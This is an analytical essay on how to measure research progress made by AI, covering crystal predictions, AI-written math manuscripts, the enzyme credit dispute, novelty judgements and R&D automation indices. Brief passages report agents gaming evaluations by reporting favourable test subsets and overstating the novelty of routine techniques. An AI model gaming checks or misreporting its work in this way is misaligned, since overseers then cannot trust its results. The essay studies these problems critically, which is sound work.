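Progress is cumulative when later results build on earlier ones to go further. Carrying digits contributes to this kind of progress because long multiplication relies on it. A program could print a million correct sums in French, many of them never written down before, but no later result would need any of them.

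A count of outputs can mislead in four ways. Many items may be near copies of one another. They may differ enormously in value, though each adds one to the total. Nobody has checked them, so some may be wrong. And the total doesn't show whether anyone has used an item to make something else, which cumulative progress requires.

### Near copies and the effective number

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs. Nine hundred are near copies of one design, and the other 100 all differ. That makes 101 kinds, about a tenth of the output count. But even a count of 101 makes the set seem more varied than it is, since nine in ten outputs share nearly the same design.

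Ecologists face this problem when one species makes up most of a forest. One of their solutions is the effective number:

effective number = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …)

Here each *s* is the share of outputs in one kind. The large group has a share of 0.9, and its square is 0.81. Each of the 100 outputs that are alone in their kind has a share of 0.001, and the squares of these shares add up to 0.0001. The effective number is therefore 1/0.8101, or about 1.2. It would be 101 if the outputs were spread evenly over the 101 kinds.

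The effective number reflects what the model usually produces, and rare kinds barely affect it. If one of the 100 single outputs turns out to be a breakthrough, 1.2 is a poor summary of the set, so it makes sense to give both numbers. Both also depend on what someone counts as a near copy, and the automatic measures of text novelty are unreliable at identifying near copies.

### What happened to 2.2 million crystals?

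The best-known example of a huge count comes from GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts which crystals would be stable. *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery* (Merchant, Batzner et al., 2023) reported that GNoME had found 2.2 million new structures. DeepMind described this as equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

A crystal counts as stable here if its atoms couldn't reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known crystals, so the result depends on which crystals it is compared with. GNoME's 2.2 million predicted crystals were stable compared with earlier lists, but many would break down into other crystals that GNoME had predicted. When the researchers included the new predictions in the comparison, about 381,000 remained, a drop of more than four-fifths before anyone tried to make the crystals.

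In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri examined some of the remaining predictions. They found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many of the predicted compounds were trivial variations on known ones, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce to be practical. They also objected to the word "materials", which they would reserve for compounds that do something potentially useful. They still expected the full list to contain some strikingly new compounds.

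By the time the GNoME paper came out, laboratories had made 736 of the predicted crystals without relying on GNoME. This is good evidence that the predictions can be right, but it doesn't show that anyone built on them.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make 58 predicted compounds, chosen using data from DeepMind and a public database. In 2023 its operators reported that it had made 41 of them in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the measurements in 2024 and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements are mixed at random over the same positions in the crystal. The predicted structures gave each element its own positions, so known compounds appeared on the list as new ones.

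GNoME's clearest use so far may be its huge set of energy calculations, which Merchant and colleagues used to train models that predict how atoms move. These models can help with materials that were never on GNoME's list. To use one of the crystals themselves, chemists would have to find a recipe for making it, measure the product and show that it does some job better than existing materials. Merchant and colleagues reported the figure of 2.2 million crystals before almost all of that work had been done.

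### Counting solved problems

Counts of mathematical proofs have similar faults, even though a proof needs no laboratory. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, surveyed all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the preprint site arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. A language model found statements about the use of AI in 3,575 of the papers, and 1,712 of these described a substantive contribution from AI, such as help with a proof. The share of all papers reporting such a contribution rose from 1.39% in March to 14.09% in August.

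The survey found 717 records of named open problems in those 1,712 papers and labelled 510 of them as fully resolved, based on what the papers' authors wrote about their own work. Jin and colleagues warn that this is not a count of problems solved by AI, and their list of the 50 oldest problems labelled as resolved shows why.

The oldest entry is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, dated 1913, when Ramanujan posed the question. Trygve Nagell answered it in 1948. The AI systems named in the entry include Aristotle, which can translate proofs into Lean, so the paper probably formalised a known proof. The list also includes a theorem that Alexander Grothendieck proved in the 1950s. The sum-product conjecture of Erdős and Szemerédi seems to appear twice, because two papers claimed to disprove a version of it.

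The problems also differ widely in age. The survey found dates for 329 of the 717 records. Of these problems, 92 were from before 2000 and 36 were from 2026. A question that specialists have struggled with for decades adds one to the total, the same as a question posed and answered within a few months.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. A family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

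The number of families is a better starting point than the number of manuscripts. The effective number can't be higher than this, and equals it only when every family is the same size. But the other manuscripts in a family aren't necessarily redundant. For example, a second proof of a theorem can be valuable if its method works on other problems.

The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of them, although some of the results are only partial solutions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Other mathematicians suspect that the model wrote some of the questions itself. If so, OpenAI could raise the total by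 having the model pose more questions that it can answer.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Those two manuscripts were, in a small way, cumulative work, and they failed along with the result they depended on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that the company revised 14 more and that, according to a company representative, about half of the results had come out without full verification.

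Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, a rate of 0.4%, but this counts only errors that were found within a day and were serious enough for withdrawal. Eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems received closer scrutiny. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a checking system called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each one, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after revision, which suggests that a typical manuscript may need repairs even when its theorem is true.

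By late November, about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean. That is strong evidence for those results, provided the Lean statement matches the claim in the paper. In September, OpenAI released a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the solution's Lean code doesn't correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does accurately reflect a solution, but anyone who wants to extend the method needs to know which argument the computer checked.

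Readers also need to understand the proofs. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on a favourite problem. Such a manuscript may still be useful, because mathematicians can apply a verified theorem without understanding its proof. But they can't adapt the proof's method to other problems until someone works out what it is.

In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examines the manuscripts for 38 of the 372 families and looks for new lemmas (smaller results that help to prove larger ones), constructions and inequalities that could be reused. Xie separates new tools from established ones and from new combinations. This inventory is more useful than a count of manuscripts because later proofs build on lemmas and methods. But Xie calls the judgements of novelty provisional and leaves possible reuse for further study.

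### More code, but not many more releases

In software, it is easier to see where a gain disappears because edits, releases and often downloads leave public records. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

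Suppose both figures apply to a project that used to make 100 edits and 10 releases a year. It now makes 280 edits and 13 releases, so each release takes about 22 edits instead of 10. Some of the extra edits may correct mistakes in AI-written code, or developers may be splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Or the time spent writing code may never have limited releases, and testing and deciding what to build may still take as long as before.

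Downloads aren't a perfect measure of value either. A release that closes a security hole may be very valuable to existing users without attracting new ones, and a good program can take years to become popular. Still, someone who counted only edits would think these developers had nearly tripled their output. Earlier experiments often had to stop at counting output. Cui and colleagues, for example, studied 4,867 developers at three companies and found that those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, but we can't tell from the number of completed tasks whether the companies' products got better.

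### How to measure what later work builds on

The simplest way to include influence in a count is to weight each item by one plus its number of citations. Ten uncited patents have a total weight of 10. If later patents cite one of them 40 times, the total rises to 50.

*A Penny for Your Quotes* (Trajtenberg, 1990) compared two ways of counting patents on CT scanners. Totals weighted by citations closely followed independent estimates of the social value of improvements in the scanners. The plain number of patents instead followed companies' research spending, which illustrates that raw counts tend to measure effort.

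Citations can't distinguish work that opens a new direction from work that people cite alongside its predecessors. Funk and Owen-Smith proposed the disruption index for this purpose in 2017. To calculate it for a paper, you sort later papers into three groups. Let *A* be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *C* the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. Then

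disruption = (*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B* + *C*)

The index runs from −1 to 1. Suppose 12 later papers cite only the paper in question, 4 cite both it and its references, and 4 cite only its references. The index is (12 − 4)/20 = 0.4, so the paper has partly replaced the work it came from. If instead 4 cited only the paper and 12 cited both, the index would be −0.4, and the paper would count as consolidating earlier work.

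The index is a poor measure of the size of a paper's effect. A paper with two citations scores 1 if no other paper cites its references, while a paper that thousands of people use may score close to 0. Anyone who reports the index should therefore also give the number of citations.

Influence can also leave traces in wording when nobody cites the source. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compared the text of each American patent with earlier and later ones. They looked for patents unlike what came before and like what came after:

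importance = similarity to later patents / similarity to earlier patents

In a made-up example, a patent with a similarity of 0.3 to later patents and 0.1 to earlier ones scores 3, while a routine patent in the same field with a similarity of 0.3 to both scores 1. The measure works for old patents that have no formal citations. But it can't show that later inventors got the idea from a patent, because several people may have started writing about the same thing at once.

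### Is research becoming less disruptive?

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) applied the disruption index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, measuring each one five years after publication. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by 92 to 100%, depending on the field. The number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, even though the total number of papers grew enormously. If this is right, growth in the number of papers greatly overstates growth in highly disruptive work.

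*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst et al., 2024) attributes the trend to gaps in the databases. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so *B* and *C* are both zero and the index is exactly 1 once anyone cites the paper. Most of these papers did have references that were missing from the database, and such gaps are more common in older records.

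Suppose, for example, that papers with complete records always average 0.02. If 30% of the records from one period lack references, the overall average is 0.31. If only 2% lack them in a later period, the average is 0.04, a fall of 87% even though the papers themselves haven't changed.

The original team replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They still found a significant decline when they used the critics' data and excluded papers without references. They also said that the critics' dataset contained nearly three times as many such papers as their own, and that other measures of disruptiveness show the same trend.

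The reply makes it hard to dismiss the decline as purely a data error. But with millions of papers, even a tiny decline is statistically significant, so its size matters more than its statistical significance. The original drop of over 90% looks much too large, given how much missing references can raise the early averages. Petersen and colleagues also pointed out in 2024 that papers now cite far more sources than they used to, so a later paper is more likely to share at least one of them, which pushes the index down.

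These flaws would also affect the scores of AI-written papers. Some documents in Gupta and Pruthi's experiment borrowed a method without crediting it, and the missing reference would make such a document look more disruptive than one that cited its source.

### The case for counting

Counts are available on the day of release and take little effort to produce. They are a reasonable guide to progress when the share of valuable items stays constant. If one paper in a hundred is important, a field that publishes twice as many papers should get twice as many important ones. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has argued that the share is roughly constant for creative people, whose most productive periods also tend to contain the most successes.

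AI systems can easily change that share. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) points out that much of how research is organised, including publication counts, relies on the assumption that a result takes a long time to produce and that its author has checked it. Neither has to be true when agents do the work. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in its release took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A hundred papers from 2016 and a hundred from such a system are therefore not comparable amounts of research, regardless of which set is better.

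A stronger argument for counting is that progress needs many variations to select from. Arthur and Polak's program built its 8-bit adder only after trying a huge number of circuits, nearly all of them useless. By this reasoning, GNoME's list could be worth having even if almost none of its entries lead to further progress.

But their program tested every circuit automatically, and selection is rarely that easy. Suppose that one crystal in a hundred is useful and a laboratory can make and test 100 crystals a year. If it picks them at random from a list of 1,000, it should find one useful crystal a year. If the list grows to 10,000 with the same proportion useful, it should still find one. A longer list helps only if the laboratory also gets better at choosing what to test, or can test more. Weitzman saw the same limit in economic growth.

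### What to report beside a count

A developer who announces a total could publish a few more figures at little extra cost:

| Figure | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts, and who chose the tasks | Totals that only reflect more attempts or easier questions |
| Number of kinds, and the effective number | Near copies |
| Expert ratings of a random sample | Treating trivial and important items alike |
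| Share checked, by what method, with later corrections | Errors |
| Uses by people outside the developer's team | Work that leads nowhere |

The random sample is particularly informative for the effort it takes. Experts can't read 722 manuscripts quickly, but they could read 50 closely. If they found no serious error, the error rate in the whole set would probably be below 6%. The developer's selection of highlights can't support such an estimate, however many experts approve of it.

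Figures on use by others are the hardest to get in time. The disruption index usually needs five years of later papers, so nobody can calculate it for OpenAI's October manuscripts until late 2031. OpenAI's flagship went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra between September and November 2026, so an evaluator who waited for the index would learn about a system that OpenAI had replaced many times. An evaluator could count citations after three months, but early citations depend heavily on publicity, and people need time to find uses for even a very good idea.

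Direct dependence shows up sooner, because software packages list the other packages they need and Lean proofs name the lemmas they use. Within weeks, evaluators can count how many outside projects rely on a new package or lemma. They can also repeat Arthur and Polak's experiment by removing an item and seeing what stops working. Neither method detects influence that passes only through ideas. The proof of Erdős Problem #728 closely follows an earlier argument by Pomerance, but a proof can do that without using any of his theorems, and a search of its dependencies would then miss the connection.

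## What changes when AI systems make and judge the derived work?

Colleagues who suspect that a scientist borrowed an idea can ask what the scientist read and who they talked to. A language model can't reliably answer such questions, because it keeps no record of which training text led to which sentence. Its idea may have come from the training data, from a paper it looked up during the task, or from the user's prompt. If another model judges whether the idea is new, it may have the same gaps in its knowledge as the first.

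### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes, and chose 20 to examine more closely. An agent noticed a string of short, repeating pieces of DNA beside one of these genes. The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

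Anthropic called the system ART and said its function was still unknown. It also said its scientists had given only high-level direction. They had asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) adds that they supplied five starting examples but did not publish the exact prompts.

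Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he had found the same enzymes in 2022 and studied them ever since. His team calls them "jumbotrons", after the jumbo phages that carry them. The team had not published its findings, but it had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre had shared his dissertation and a paper on jumbotrons with Claude, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material.

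Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself. The company claims credit for recognising the pattern of repeats next to it. Mestre says his team found those repeats more than a year earlier.

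Mestre doubts that the agents could have found the system so quickly without help, because jumbotrons are rare and their repeats are hard to tell from random DNA. Both teams also analysed data from the same 2022 experiment, which recorded the viral RNA in a microbe infected by jumbo phages. The journalists saw messages and figures that seem to show that Claude was extensively involved in his research. These support his claim to have been first but can't show what Anthropic did with his conversations. The shared data are fairly weak evidence of copying, since anyone who wanted to know whether the phages use these repeats would have reason to look there. Mestre acknowledges that it could be a coincidence.

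In October, NDTV reported that there was no established evidence that Anthropic had used his unpublished work. If the company's account is right, Claude's idea was new to Claude, or P-creative in Boden's sense, so it counts as evidence of ability even though it wasn't new to the world. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the journalists that many people in the field knew about these systems. A search of published papers can't find what researchers know but haven't published.

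Mathematicians had a similar dispute in September over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for about a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and posted their proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says that OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says that its investigation ruled out any influence from his Codex prompts. Both statements could be true, because a rumour that a famous problem is close to being solved is a valuable hint about where to use computing power, even for someone who hasn't seen the prompts or proofs.

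### How well do agents judge their own novelty?

Models can also be wrong about whether their ideas are new. The system card for Mythos 5.2 said that the model overestimated the novelty of small variations. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) later found a similar problem, described in *Automating ML for Science*, in agents trying to improve published scientific models. The agents worked on 25 tasks, from forecasting carbon to finding dead trees in aerial images, with eight graphics processors and 12 hours per task.

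At least one agent beat the best published result on every benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved results by 10.4% on average. Nearly all the gains came from standard engineering. Each of the three agents that the researchers analysed in detail used adjusting training settings as its most common strategy. Yet the agents presented standard techniques as creative ideas, which Zhong and colleagues call "novelty miscalibration".

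Two of the largest gains came from ordinary methods. In a task that involved finding cones in images of Mars, Opus replaced the object detector with another well-known one, and the accuracy score rose from 16.5 to 30.4. In a task about electric power grids, it added a version of the evaluation metric to the training objective and changed two settings, which cut the error by 64.4%. The improvements are useful, but a reader who saw only the numbers might expect a new idea behind them.

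When the researchers added instructions for developing research ideas and managing experiments, the average gain rose to 20.1% for Opus and from 4.4% to 8.1% for Codex, and the agents' approaches became more varied. The agents' original lack of ideas was therefore partly due to how they were instructed. All the models tested were several months old when the study came out, so newer ones may judge novelty better.

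### Do AI judges favour their own work?

A judge that gives its own model's work a higher score isn't necessarily biased, because the work may be better. To separate the two, evaluators can have each model rate both its own work and another's, then compare the ratings with those of human experts. Here are some invented scores out of 10:

| | Work by model A | Work by model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
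| Judge A | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Judge B | 7.0 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| Human experts | 6.6 | 6.3 | 0.3 |

Judge A overstates its own model's lead by 0.7 points, and judge B understates that lead by 0.1. Without the experts, evaluators would know that the judges disagreed by 0.8 points, but not which was further off. Two models could also both overrate AI-written work in general. That would fit the experiment by Sinhahajari and colleagues, in which LLM judges preferred research questions from models and experts preferred those from people.

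Zhong and colleagues looked for favouritism in a different task, detecting cheating. In a pilot study, agents had gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting only a favourable part of the test set. The researchers then tightened the rules and had Claude Opus audit the runs. To check whether Opus was lenient towards Claude, they had three other agents re-audit half of each agent's runs. The auditors agreed on every verdict, and none of them found cheating.

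Agreement on clean runs is weak evidence, because even a lenient auditor would pass them. Auditors from all three model families also caught every known case of cheating in the pilot, which is more reassuring. But cheating is easier to define than novelty. An auditor can check whether an agent read the test data, whereas a judge of novelty has to know the literature, and two copies of one model will know the same parts of it.

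### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

Anthropic faced this problem when it tried to measure how much of its own research Claude does. Its R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without people. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close direction, while at AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

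Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above. Its own models made these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate AI-generated work.

The line between AL3 and AL4 matters most, because so much of the work lies close to it. Suppose that 10% of the work is really at AL4 and 80% at AL3, and that the rating models wrongly promote one AL3 item in five. The index would then show

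10% + (0.2 × 80%) = 26%

A moderate bias could more than double the true figure, though this doesn't show that the true figure is 10%. The rise since February is harder to attribute to bias. If the models had made the same mistake in February, an index below 1% would mean that less than 5% of the work was at AL3, so Claude's role would still have grown greatly. This holds only if the raters and the records stayed comparable.

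Outside evaluators could check the ratings by having people rate a random sample of the work. With 400 pieces, they could estimate the share at AL4 to within about four percentage points. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data, partly so that they can monitor these figures.

METR has examined a related question, how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main result, that the models' benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, although it had been available for only part of the period.

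A faster rise in scores doesn't confirm the index's 26%, because the index measures who does the work and METR measured how quickly the results improve. Readers also can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says the details could help others speed up too.

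Some measures don't need an AI judge. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking several quantities, including capital's share of research spending. If a company's spending on computing grows relative to salaries, that is a sign of automation that an accountant can verify. It is only a rough sign, because the company may be buying computing power to train bigger models.

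### Many agents, few independent discoveries

When 950 people reach the same conclusion separately, the agreement is strong evidence. When 950 copies of one model do, they may all be making the same mistake. Suppose a company asks *n* agents to estimate how promising an enzyme is, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates is then as reliable as the average of

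*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 950 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, this comes to about 10. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also 10.

The formula applies to agreement, not to searching. Anthropic's agents could divide up a huge database, and only one of them had to notice the repeats. But if Claude tends to overlook certain kinds of patterns, all 950 agents will probably miss them.

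An independent confirmation needs a different method or a different source of ideas. In August, Anthropic reported that a Claude model had proved that more than 66% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the line where the Riemann hypothesis places all of them. The best earlier result was about 42%. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that an independent proof later reached the same figure by another method. That second proof is better evidence than many more runs of the same model would have been.

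Agents become even less independent when they pass on notes. Li and colleagues tested agents on 36 engineering tasks, letting them use experience from earlier work. Within a task, this usually improved the next solution, because the agent kept its useful discoveries. But the agent could also carry forward a wrong conclusion or stick with an approach that had stopped improving.

Experience from other tasks had mixed effects as well. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered Gemini-3.1-Pro's by 0.017. DeepSeek's gain was enough to change the ranking, since it is about three times the gap between the models that ranked second and fourth without that experience. Gemini's loss is small and could be due to chance.

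Experience that helps AI agents is a modest form of cumulative progress, but it also changes how evaluators should count discoveries. If ten agents start from the same notes and all choose the same method, evaluators should count that as one discovery. If the notes contain an error, the ten results may match only because every agent repeated it.

### When AI text enters the literature

AI output also changes the literature that evaluators search to check whether something is new. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave swarms of agents a topic and told them to make progress. Within weeks, the agents produced so many notes, drafts and proofs that the researchers estimate a full review would take months. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they don't claim that everything is correct or new. They released the whole collection unedited, as it stood on 25 September.

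Someone who searches for an idea next year may find it in one of those drafts. If the draft's argument is wrong, it is a poor precedent, and a person who later gets the argument right deserves credit. If the draft is correct but nobody has read it, the idea is technically old, even though no scientist knew about it. A model trained on the collection may also repeat the idea without naming the source.

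A larger literature also makes it easier to miss a precedent. Suppose that 50 of 100 candidate ideas already exist somewhere and that a search finds precedents for 80% of those. The search finds nothing for the remaining 60 ideas, of which 50 are new and 10 are old, so calling all 60 new would be wrong 17% of the time. If the search finds only half of the precedents, 25 of the 75 remaining ideas are old, and the error rate rises to 33%.

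AI can also improve searches, as it did when GPT-5 found forgotten solutions to Erdős problems. Which effect is larger probably depends on the field. Mathematicians can search a mostly open literature for a theorem. But Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that agents can't read publications behind paywalls, so an idea may look new to an agent only because it couldn't open the right paper.

### Logs and family trees

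Developers could settle some of these disputes by keeping dated logs of every prompt, every source an agent opened and every hint from a person. In the enzyme case, a log would show whether Anthropic's scientists had steered the agents towards jumbo phages. An outsider could search the log for the word "jumbotron", which a model is unlikely to invent by itself.

Logs can be too long to read in full. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words, which would take a person about 760 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Evaluators can only search or sample a log that long. Logs may also contain trade secrets and other people's unpublished work. And they don't show what a model learned in training, so evaluators would also need a dated record of the training data to determine that.

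Recording which output descends from which is easier. Li and colleagues did this by telling their agents to save a version of their code after each iteration and to keep a journal. Evaluators can use such records to trace a thousand programs back to the few ideas they started from. If one result turns out to be wrong, they can also find everything that relied on it, as OpenAI had to do when a faulty construction affected several of its manuscripts.

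### Removal tests

Evaluators can find out whether a hint mattered by removing it and running the agents again. Suppose agents find the repeats in 12 of 20 runs when the prompt mentions jumbo phages, and in 2 of 20 when it doesn't. The hint made a large difference, but the two successes show that the model can sometimes find the repeats without it. Evaluators can test a retrieved paper the same way, by blocking access to it.

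The cost of repeating a run without some source of help depends on the task. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 cost $89.90 per attempt on average, so repeating all 36 tasks three times would cost about $9,700. With LongCat-2.0, at $3.90 per attempt, it would cost about $420. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that the Navier–Stokes run would have cost a customer several million to about ten million dollars, so nobody is likely to repeat it 20 times.

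Since evaluators can't remove a single document from a finished model's training, they can test an older model instead. Anthropic could repeat the enzyme search, with the same harness and prompts, on a model finished before Mestre's team told Claude about the repeats. If that model also found the repeats, those conversations weren't necessary for the discovery. If it failed, the result would be ambiguous, because older models are usually weaker.

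### Crediting a gain to the new idea

When an agent improves an existing method, the most useful check is to tune the older method with the same resources. Suppose an agent uses 96 hours of processor time to add an idea of its own to a program, and the program's score rises from 100 to 108. An engineer then uses the same amount of processor time to tune the original program, without the new idea, and reaches 107. Tuning alone accounts for 7 of the 8 points, so the new idea can be credited with at most 1.

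Even that point may be noise. If repeated training runs give each score a standard error of 0.8 points, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.1

The 95% confidence interval for the idea's contribution then runs from about −1.2 to 3.2 points. To distinguish a gain of 1 point from zero, the evaluator would need about five times as many runs of each program.

The comparison assumes that the agent tuned its own version too. If it didn't, tuning might increase its lead, so the evaluator should tune both programs equally. It also helps to remove only the new idea from the agent's version, because if the score stays at 108, the idea contributed nothing to it.

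Few studies tune the original model with as much computing time as the agent had. Zhong and colleagues measured gains against the best published models, which they had carefully reproduced. But an agent with eight processors for 12 hours has 96 processor-hours, and they didn't report tuning each original model for that long. Since the agents mostly adjusted settings and swapped components, a well-tuned older method might have matched much of their improvement. This check roughly doubles the computing bill.

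### Blind review by experts

A comparison at equal compute shows how much an idea improves results, but someone still has to judge whether the idea is new. Reviewers should not know whether a person or an AI agent did the work. They also should not see the agent's own claims of novelty, since agents tend to exaggerate how new their work is. An editor may have to rewrite the work in a neutral style first, because reviewers can often guess from the prose whether a person or an agent wrote it.

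The main burden of checking is the time it takes experts. In a survey of 637 scientists cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Developers can reduce the work by asking experts to review only a random sample and any results due to be announced. Developers also need to choose experts from exactly the right field. A general biologist might have found ART entirely new, while Shipman would probably have recognised it at once. But the experts most likely to recognise a discovery are often working on the same thing, so consulting them often means showing unpublished results to rivals.
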